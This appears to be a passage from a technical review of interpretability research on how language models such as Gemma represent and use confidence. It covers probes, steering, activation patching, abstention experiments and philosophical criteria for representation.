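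$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $M$ is the behaviour, such as stated confidence. If corrupting the input lowers stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.05 and restoring one hidden state brings it back to 0.25, the recovery is 25%.

### How Gemma rates its answers

Kumaran and colleagues used all five interventions on Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contains a trivia question, Gemma's earlier answer, and an instruction to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each rating starts with a different token, so the first token identifies it.

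The request for a rating comes after the answer, and each position attends only to earlier ones, so the hidden state at the line break after the answer can't depend on the request. If that state shapes the rating, Gemma must evaluate its answers before the request appears, though the prompt does open by introducing an answer as one the model gave earlier, which might hint that an evaluation will follow. Alternatively, Gemma might work out its confidence at the final colon, just before it writes the rating.

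For steering, the researchers built a vector by comparing the 25 answers that Gemma rated highest with the 25 it rated lowest. All 50 were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They added it at 6% or 15% of the length of a typical hidden state. At the line break, this raised or lowered the ratings most in layers 21 to 25, while at the final colon the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. As a control, they also steered at the token right after the line break, which did not change the ratings.

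The patching experiment first replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the line break's hidden state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered −1.4%, effectively nothing. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, since the model computes the rating directly from that state. Ablation gave the same pattern, with ratings partly disrupted by replacing the line break or the final colon with an average, but not by replacing the token after the line break.

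The swaps test whether the line break carries confidence or only the content of the answer. When the researchers inserted the line break's state from a low-rated answer into the run for a high-rated one, the rating dropped, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings caused some disruption. Beyond this disruption, swaps between high- and low-rated answers moved the rating toward that of the answer the state came from. The researchers matched the two runs in each swap on the length of the question and answer.

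To trace the signal's route, they used a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in groups of twelve layers. Stopping the final colon from attending to the line break after the answer changed about 21% of the ratings. The control, which stopped it from attending to the token after the line break, changed about 10%. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer also changed only about 10%, so the colon does not seem to evaluate the answer afresh. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The information apparently goes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

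The route was harder to find with the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon. Blocking the direct link had no effect there, probably because the information could pass through the tokens between them. When no position could attend to the answer, 70% of ratings changed. Letting only the line break attend to it reduced this to 40%, which suggests that the line break carries a good part of the information but not all of it.

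Kumaran and colleagues found that the line break was also important in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on mathematics problems and MMLU. On MMLU, where Gemma gives mostly high ratings, the swaps mainly raised low ratings.

### Decodable where interventions do nothing

The finding that matters most for probes concerns the control positions.

| Position | Stated confidence decodable? | Effect of intervening |
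|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | Weakly (R-squared about 0.2) | None |
| Line break after the answer | Yes (about 0.75) | Strongest around layer 25 |
| Next token | Yes, but only from later layers | None |
| Final colon | Yes, but only from later layers | Strongest after layer 30 |

Probes recovered both stated confidence and correctness at the token after the line break, but steering, patching, ablating and swapping that token's state did not change the ratings. Probing alone would not have revealed this. The token can attend to the answer and the line break, so it picks up information about confidence that the rating does not depend on. The same problem arises in neuroscience when activity spills over into a brain area that plays no part in the decision.

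Gemma computes the first token of its answer from its state at the last token before the answer, so that state reflects how strongly the model favours the first token. If the confidence rating were only a readout of this preference, intervening on the state should change the rating. Steering, patching and ablation at this position all failed to change it.

However, a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering, ablating the line break didn't change the ratings, but patching and swapping at the same position did. Probes found information about confidence throughout the reasoning, especially near its end, so the model could probably still carry it to the final colon without the line break. Ablation alone would have wrongly suggested that the line break was irrelevant. In Gemma, the evidence against a role for the control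 token is stronger because four kinds of intervention gave the same result.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states at the line break merely repeat output probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. The hidden states explained a further 38%. (This is lower than the R-squared of 0.75 would suggest, perhaps because the two analyses penalised large weights differently.) But the six summaries cover only the answer Gemma gave, not how it divided the remaining probability among other answers, so some of the 38% could still be ordinary uncertainty about which answer is right.

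### Unnatural states and hidden pathways

An intervention may put the model into a state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural hidden states fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre.

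An intervention that pushes activations outside their natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But if the new state activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and that pathway happens to produce the expected behaviour, the experiment will appear to confirm a mechanism that doesn't operate in ordinary runs.

Kumaran and colleagues checked for unnatural states by measuring the cosine similarity between each changed hidden state and the original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between natural states at the line break on different questions, it is mostly 0.998 to 1. Patching, ablation and the weaker steering stayed within that range, at about 0.999. The stronger steering gave 0.992 to 0.994, below that range, although the paper describes all the interventions as within natural variation.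 Steering at lower strengths still changed the ratings, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger setting. The control token's state moved about as far without affecting the ratings, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

Distance from natural states is a poor test for hidden pathways, though. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added pathways to four language models that were inactive on every prompt in the test set. By switching these pathways off, they could find out which interventions depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", they tested whether distance to the nearest natural state could identify which of the interventions that produced the expected word had worked through a planted pathway. It did worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.21 to 0.46, because those interventions tended to lie closer to natural states than the others.

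Their alternative is to rerun the model with every later neuron held within its usual range for that output, and measure how much of the effect disappears. This identified the misleading interventions well (AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00) when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In one grammar test on Qwen 2.5 7B, about 30% did. For that test, the researchers had optimised the intervention to produce a given answer while keeping it out of the directions the model mainly uses.

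Kumaran and colleagues did not optimise their steering vectors to change the ratings, which makes an accidental hidden pathway less likely. Swaps also insert a state that the model itself produced, although in a different run. Holding later neurons within their usual ranges during both experiments would be a more direct check.

The interventions may also act through a feature other than confidence, such as fame. Gemma probably gives high ratings more often to answers about famous people, so states taken from highly rated answers also tend to carry information about fame. Swaps between answers with similar ratings control for disruption, but not for features correlated with confidence. The researchers ruled out hedging words, since none of the answers contained any. To rule out fame, they could apply the specificity test to the intervention, swapping states between equally rated answers about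 people who differ in fame, and between differently rated answers about equally famous people.

### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

Earlier work on the mechanics of confidence studied next-token probabilities rather than stated confidence. Stolfo and colleagues (2024) described two kinds of neurons in the last feed-forward layer that regulate these probabilities. Entropy neurons make the probabilities more even or more concentrated by changing the scale of the final hidden state. Token-frequency neurons shift the probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency.

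Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components responsible for stated confidence in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the prompt with the right one. In some cases, the model's stated confidence then fell sharply. The researchers searched these cases for the components, measuring stated confidence as the average logit of high ratings (70 to 99) minus that of low ratings (0 to 30).

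In Qwen, keeping only 3,000 of 527,743 possible connections between components preserved most of the effect. Removing the top 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings across both models and two sets of questions. The important components were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across datasets. Several early components of Llama also ranked highly in the search, but ablating them one at a time made no difference.

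Intervening on ten components improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and ablation reduced Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018. These figures alone don't show that the ratings became more informative, because giving every answer the same rating can also produce a low ECE.

The circuit is good evidence about what produces high stated confidence, but much weaker evidence about uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues treat their logit measure as a proxy for stated confidence, not for the model's uncertainty. They also selected cases in which the truth made the model less confident, whereas a working uncertainty signal should usually do the opposite.

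### When probes beat the stated number

A model's stated confidence can be nearly useless for predicting its errors even when its hidden states predict them well. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while probes had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token. First-token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.70, so the output probabilities contained some of the information missing from the stated confidence.

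Sometimes a probe and the model's stated confidence differ only in calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 study of a model that predicts real events, a probe and the model's stated probabilities ranked forecasts equally well, with AUROCs of about 0.76. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. But a probe trained on outcomes learns how often the model is right, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with detecting the model's internal uncertainty.

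A fairer comparison recalibrates the stated confidence on the same data as the probe. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Qwen3 14B, a reasoning model, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. On trivia similar to the training data, recalibration cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015. On three other sets of factual questions, the recalibrated confidence had an average ECE of 0.27, compared with about 0.06 for the probe. Neither method was trained on those three sets, so training on them can't explain the probe's advantage.

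A probe can also detect something related to errors that isn't doubt. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly put a wrong result in an earlier step. Probes detected the corrupted problems with AUROCs above 0.98, but were near chance at predicting which of them would end in a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two values, and answers at each value had indistinguishable error rates. The probes' label was the presence of a wrong number, so their success doesn't show that the models doubted their final answers, although the paper describes the result as knowing but not saying.

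Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain an accurate signal of uncertainty but that their stated confidence does not reflect it. In Qwen 2.5 7B, linear probes predicted both how often the model answered a question correctly (R-squared 0.55) and the confidence it stated (R-squared 0.85). The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

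Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of separate signals than they seem. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state both record the model's chance of being right, with a little noise in each. If one probe read only the first number and another read only the second, their directions would be perpendicular but their outputs would be almost identical. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random ones, but redundant information could produce that result too. Using differences between averages instead of probes, they found similarities as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem. Comparing the two readouts question by question is safer.

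Their steering results are clearer. Steering Llama 3.1 8B moved its average stated confidence on trivia from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%. The steering vectors were up to 75% as long as a typical hidden state, far larger than those Kumaran and colleagues used. Their steering vectors also came from prompts that told the model how confident to be, so the direction may represent how confident to sound rather than how sure the model is.

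Miao and Ungar then steered the model on each question by the amount needed to make its stated confidence match the accuracy probe's output. On mathematics problems, this cut Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. The improvement shows that researchers can connect the two signals from outside, but leaves open whether the model connects them on its own.

### Training a model to report what a probe finds

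Instead of steering the model, researchers can train it to connect its internal signal to its stated confidence. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each question and trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many were right. The preregistered version failed. It kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly every training example had a high confidence value, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. An exploratory version that kept all the questions raised it to 0.774. Training on shuffled confidence values gave 0.501, so learning the format was not enough to produce the improvement. The trained model almost always reported either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points.

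Xi and colleagues had the reasoning model answer questions, replaced the confidence it stated with a probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited text. On new sets of factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113 and the AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. The same training without the replacement left the ECE at 0.522.

Xi and colleagues also trained a model on the share of its sampled answers that were correct, a more accurate label than the probe's score. Surprisingly, this model was less well calibrated on the new questions, with an ECE of 0.227, twice that of the model trained on the probe's scores. They suggest that the probe's scores depend on information in the hidden state, which the model can learn to use, while the measured share also varies in ways the model can only memorise.

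*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proposes that calibration training in general works in a similar way, by improving a late step that turns an existing signal into a stated number. Its evidence comes from observing hidden states where the model writes its confidence, not from intervening on them. If the explanation is right, training shows that the signal was available to the model, but not that the model used it before training, because training may have created the link between the signal and the stated number.

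The probe used as the teacher mostly indicated which questions the model could answer, and was much worse at ranking different answers to the same question (AUROC 0.65). When Qwen chose the same wrong option in every ordering of a multiple-choice question, the probe's average score was still 0.67. An error detector should score such answers low, but a signal of the model's own uncertainty should not, since the model isn't wavering between options.

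### Whether the signal must track the chance of being right

The interventions on Gemma show that a signal at the line break drives its confidence ratings. This signal might represent the chance that the answer is right, or something closer to a willingness to stand by it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tried to distinguish the two. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, they saw each answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that stated confidence predicted abstention independently of output probability, even though it tracked correctness less well than output probability did.

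This gap alone doesn't rule out that stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 50%, its ratings would perfectly predict whether it answered, regardless of how well they predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that calibrated output probability could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). If the remainder still contained an estimate of correctness, it should have predicted both.

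Results from hidden states were similar. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the prompt had mentioned that option. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. Their readings were also roughly independent across questions, and comparing readings avoids the problem with comparing directions alone.

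A model can be confident of a misconception, so requiring its uncertainty signal to closely match whether its answers are correct would reject some genuine signals.

But a signal's effect on the stated number can't be enough to show that it represents uncertainty either. A direction that simply made the model more likely to write "90" would pass every steering test in this section. The signal must also track the model's own uncertainty, meaning how it divides its belief among possible answers. For multiple-choice questions without reasoning, the option probabilities measure this fairly directly. Much of the information that stated confidence adds to these probabilities seems to concern commitment, while the information they share could still concern uncertainty.

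To test the shared part, researchers could choose donor answers that the model is equally likely to stand by but whose option probabilities differ, and swap in the model's states from those donors after the answer. If stated confidence followed the donors' option probabilities, the signal driving it would include uncertainty. If it changed only when the model was more likely to stand by one donor answer than another, a probe trained to predict stated confidence would mainly be detecting whether the model is about to stand by its answer.

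## Testing whether the signal drives answering and abstaining

A model can learn to write "90%" by imitating how people talk about confidence, and it usually isn't penalized if the number is wrong. Choosing whether to answer is a stronger test because a model that doesn't use its uncertainty will answer questions it should have declined. Psychologists have long tested animals, which cannot rate their confidence in words, by letting them opt out of a trial when they are unsure.

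An animal could still do well without using its own uncertainty. It might learn that it tends to get trials with faint images wrong, and opt out of those. A language model could similarly decline any question that mentions an obscure person.

### Monkeys that can decline a gamble

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, designed a task that separates these explanations. Two monkeys watched moving dots and looked towards one of two targets to report the main direction of motion. A correct choice earned a drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots vanished. Choosing it earned a guaranteed drink about 80% as large. The monkeys didn't know in advance whether this option would appear, so they had to judge the direction every time.

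The monkeys chose the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief, which could be a response to difficulty alone. But when they turned the sure target down, they judged the direction more accurately than on equally difficult trials where it never appeared. If difficulty alone had guided them, accuracy would have been the same. The improvement persisted when the researchers replayed identical dot patterns, so the monkeys were using something internal that varied between trials.

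The researchers also recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of the parietal cortex. Before the sure target appeared, high activity accompanied choices of one direction and low activity accompanied choices of the other. The monkey was more likely to opt out when activity was intermediate, even among trials with identical dots. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, later found that shortly before the monkey reports a choice, neurons in this area also carry information about whether the choice is correct. Both results are correlational.

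### When models may abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* applies the opt-out task to language models in four phases. In Phase 1, models had to choose one of four options for each of 1,000 factual questions. The study's main measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen option, rescaled using separate questions to match the model's accuracy. Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. In Phase 3, the researchers steered one of the models, and in Phase 4 they told the models how confident they had to be to answer.

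GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in Phase 2. Its Phase 1 confidence could not reflect the option to abstain, which did not exist yet, but it still predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence lowered the log-odds of abstaining by 0.99. This was about ten times the effect of any of the three rivals:

- difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly in 20 runs with the options shuffled
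- a retrieval score, measuring how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question
- question embeddings, which are numerical summaries of wording and topic.

However, confidence alone was far from a complete explanation of abstention. Its pseudo-R-squared was 0.106, where 0 is no better than predicting the same abstention rate for every question.

The fitted model implies that GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence is about 77%. That figure depends on the other predictors. The threshold is 56% using the published coefficients for confidence alone. The accuracies below, for answered questions, follow from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

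| Model | Accuracy in Phase 1 | Abstained in Phase 2 | Accuracy on answered questions | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

Gemma's accuracy rose by only two points, so it declined many questions it would have got right. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. They also warned the models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model could therefore abstain because it was sure the right name was missing rather than because it was unsure.

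### Following an instructed threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be right, from 0 to 100. It should answer if that number was above a threshold $T$, and otherwise choose option 5 to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied $T$ from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, they fitted the rule

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - T_{50}}{31.0}\right), \qquad T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

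where $C$ is the Phase 1 confidence in per cent and $T_{50}$ is the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain. The 31.0 sets how gradual the change is.

Suppose GPT-4o is 80% confident and the threshold is 70%, so it should answer. Then $T_{50}$ is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6 = 46.4, and (70 − 46.4) / 31.0 = 0.76. The squeezing function turns this into a 68% chance of abstaining. Under the rule, GPT-4o's predicted chance of abstaining at 80% confidence is still 18% when the threshold is 0. With the threshold at 70%, raising its confidence to 95% lowers the chance of abstaining to 47%. GPT-4o thus responds to both its confidence and the threshold but follows the instruction loosely.

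If a model followed the instruction exactly, each extra point of confidence would raise $T_{50}$ by one point. The fitted increase was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence is about 96%, so it answers much too readily. The study describes DeepSeek as close to ideal because it calculates this $T_{50}$ as 76%, but it leaves out the difficulty term, which amounts to assuming a question that GPT-4o never answers correctly. Leaving out the term makes little difference to the result for GPT-4o.

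The contribution of confidence also varied between language models. Adding confidence to a regression that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-R-squared from 0.105 to 0.241 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.342 to 0.368 for Gemma. The original prompt had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time at thresholds below 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it always abstain at a threshold of 100%.

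### What steering changed

Steering provides the study's most direct causal evidence. In Phase 3, the researchers added a high- or low-confidence vector to Gemma's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Gemma abstained 28% of the time without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention rose to 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence steering and fell to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence steering.

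They then used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible routes. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. A direct effect outside both routes was 39% as large as the total effect. The figures sum to more than 100% because effects on log-odds do not add exactly, so they are only a rough guide to relative importance.

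The vector may carry something other than confidence. To build it, the researchers ranked questions by a margin:

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here $C_i$ is the probability of real option $i$. The experiment compared 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low ones. The probability of the best option averaged 0.64 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, while the probability of abstaining averaged 0.12 and 0.27. The groups therefore differed both in how sure Gemma was and in how close it came to abstaining, so a vector built from them could represent willingness to answer.

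The mediation analysis can't settle this, because it measures the shift in confidence as the change in the same margin. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained whenever the margin was below zero, which makes the supposed cause of the choice almost identical to the choice.

Suppose the best option has a probability of 0.37, the other three share 0.38 and abstaining has 0.25. Steering then raises the logit for abstaining by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. After the softmax, abstaining has a probability of 0.48 and the best option 0.26, so Gemma abstains. The mediation analysis would record a large shift in confidence. But the best option still has 49% of the probability shared by the four real options, so Gemma's confidence in it relative to the other three has not changed.

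The researchers recognised a similar problem in Phase 4. Confidence measured with the threshold in the prompt already reflected the decision, so they used Phase 1 confidence to predict abstention. But the mediator in Phase 3 comes from probabilities measured when the model could abstain.

### The controls and what they leave open

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. As in the work on stated confidence, they built the vector only from questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They balanced the option numbers between the two groups to keep the vector from favouring one digit. They also compared the results for each question with and without steering. When they controlled for difficulty, the share attributed to shifted confidence stayed at about 71%. But we would also expect all these results if the vector made Gemma more willing to answer.

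Another finding from the study suggests that abstention does depend on something besides confidence. Gemma's hidden states just before its Phase 1 answers predicted which questions it would later decline. After the researchers controlled for both output probability and stated confidence, the remaining signal in the hidden states still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the whole distribution over the four options barely lowered that score. The study does not identify this signal, which could be a tendency to hold back from answering certain questions.

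Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found that directions for abstaining partly overlap even when the reasons for abstaining are very different. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only one phrase. In a pair for missing knowledge, one question asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other asked about an invented novel. Other pairs contrasted clear questions with ambiguous ones, or harmless requests with harmful ones. Steering Qwen3 4B along the direction for one reason also changed how often it declined for the other reasons, while random vectors had no effect. A model can recognise a request as harmful without being unsure how to fulfil it, so the shared part of these directions is more likely to concern declining than uncertainty.

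The models are another limitation. All four are older than today's strongest, and the study focused on answers given without step-by-step reasoning.

### A design that would separate confidence from willingness

Researchers could first build the vector from Phase 1, where the prompt does not mention abstaining. They would compare questions where the model's probabilities for the four options are concentrated with questions where they are spread out, choosing the two sets so that the model later abstains equally often on both. For comparison, they could build a willingness vector from prompts that ask the same questions but encourage or discourage guessing.

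Researchers could then reverse the rule for abstaining, so that the model skips a question when it is sure instead of when it is unsure, perhaps because the test is meant to collect only guesses. Under the reversed rule, the two explanations predict different results when researchers steer the model towards "high confidence".

| What the vector carries | Usual rule | Reversed rule | Share of the best option among the four |
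|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Fewer skips | More skips | Probably rises |
| Willingness to answer | Fewer skips | Fewer skips | Stays the same |

The reversed rule is the better test because confidence might affect a decision without changing the probabilities of the options. The researchers would first need to check that the unsteered model follows both rules. Gemma's response to the original Phase 4 prompt suggests it might not follow them both.

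### Detecting and correcting errors

Checking an answer is another decision that should depend on uncertainty. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed Gemma each answer again, asked whether it was correct and let Gemma answer a second time. Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

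They interpret this by distinguishing two kinds of confidence. First-order confidence comes from the same signal that selects the answer, while second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can disagree with the answer. They argue that a first-order system can't classify its answer as wrong, because it chose the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. This argument is too strong, because the highest probability might be only 30%, and a system with only first-order confidence could then reject its answer as probably wrong.

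The data are better evidence for a separate evaluation. Among wrong answers, token probabilities predicted which ones Gemma would reject no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Stated confidence reached 0.74, and a probe at the line break after the answer reached 0.96. But token probabilities, like stated confidence, are a crude measure of how a model divides its belief among possible answers.

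The probe also predicts Gemma's verdict, and it did so closely even when the verdict was wrong. It could be detecting how strongly Gemma tends to endorse its own answer. Consistent with this, Gemma's bias towards saying yes shrank when the researchers, rather than Gemma, supplied the answers.

Predicting which errors Gemma could fix comes closer to testing for knowledge. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were correct. Stated confidence and the other behavioural measures were no better than chance at predicting which changes would succeed. The probe did modestly better, with an AUROC of 0.61. In Qwen 2.5 7B it reached 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the behavioural measures. A signal that an answer is wrong need not include the right answer, so this result suggests that the hidden state also holds information about the alternatives.

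Kumaran and colleagues then intervened on Gemma and measured its error detection by $d'$, which is 0 when a model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the hidden state at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Replacing only the line break's state with an average had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information. When both were replaced at layer 27, $d'$ was 0.31, compared with 0.82 when only the last answer token was replaced. The line break's state can therefore support error detection, but Gemma can detect errors without it.

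### Handing a question to someone else

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models defer when they should. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has been shown. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should delegate a question when the teammate is more likely to get it right.

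Many models were more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, even after Ackerman controlled for features such as topic and length. The effect was small, with partial correlations of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. When Ackerman used the entropy of the model's earlier answer instead of correctness, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5. Entropy is the fairer measure because it is closer to the model's own uncertainty.

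Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well, and models sometimes responded to them in the wrong way. Several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which is again a tendency to answer that has little to do with confidence. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone. It did so on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

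In Ackerman's second game, the prompt tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said. A control prompt says only that the earlier response was lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best showed only about half the increase that perfect performance would require. Models were also more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about, so some changes may reflect that uncertainty rather than knowledge of the earlier answer.

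### Responding to the cost of a mistake

A model that uses its confidence well should also abstain more when mistakes are expensive. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and abstaining scores 0, a model with confidence $c$ should answer when

$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

To justify answering, a model needs 50% confidence if a wrong answer loses 1 point, 91% if it loses 10 and 99% if it loses 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put such penalties in their prompts in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and found that models barely changed how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models answered almost every question even when the penalties were heavy. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

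The researchers then applied the formula to each model's stated confidence and used the result to decide when the model should abstain. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models on that exam. GPT-5 nano, for example, went from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, every model still scored below 0, the score for declining every question, so much of the improvement could come from abstaining more often.

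These results are consistent with the evidence from GPT-4o. A model can use its confidence to choose which questions to decline while keeping nearly the same threshold whatever the penalty for a mistake. Phase 4 also gave the models the threshold as a percentage, whereas here they had to work it out from the penalty. Insensitivity to penalties is therefore evidence of a poor decision rule, but it doesn't show whether that rule uses confidence. To test that, researchers need a prompt under which the model both answers and abstains often, and must then change the model's confidence while keeping the penalty the same.

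## Choosing the standard for a given claim

Suppose a linear probe reads a model's hidden state at the end of a trivia question and predicts errors on new questions with an AUROC of 0.85. Researchers then steer the model along the probe's direction, and later remove that direction, but neither intervention changes the model's answers, stated confidence or choices to abstain. Gemma showed a similar pattern at one token, where probes recovered both correctness and stated confidence but interventions did not change the ratings. Whether the model in the example represents its uncertainty depends partly on what "represents" means, and the published standards differ.

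### Decodable but apparently unused

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), in *Decoding the Brain*, reject the inference from decoding to representation in neuroscience. A successful decoder shows that an experimenter can extract information from neural activity, but the brain may not use that information or even be able to. By this standard, a probe with a perfect AUROC would not settle whether a language model represents its own uncertainty. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age even if no system uses it, and a system can likewise share a great deal of information with a variable without representing it. In the paper's sense, a state is a representation only if it affects later operations because of what it is about.

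Pohl and colleagues expect a representation to be functional, but they don't try to settle what a representation is. Under their framework, the example would count as high sensitivity with no evidence of functionality.

Philosophers who write about language models have proposed more definite conditions. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria for different theories to adapt, not as strict necessary and sufficient conditions. The probe in the example meets the information criterion, because Harding treats a low enough loss on new data as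 sufficient, but the use criterion is a problem.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, lists four conditions under which a state represents a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The information condition excludes almost nothing, since any mutual information above zero satisfies it and nearly every hidden state preserves the whole question. Whether a hidden state counts as a representation therefore depends mostly on the other three conditions.

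Yetman claims only that the four conditions together are sufficient, and stays neutral on whether each is necessary. The example therefore leaves open whether there is a representation. It also exposes a tension in the exploitability condition, because Yetman's two tests for it give different results here. Yetman at first suggests altering the state and watching the behaviour, but later treats the success of a small, simple probe as enough.

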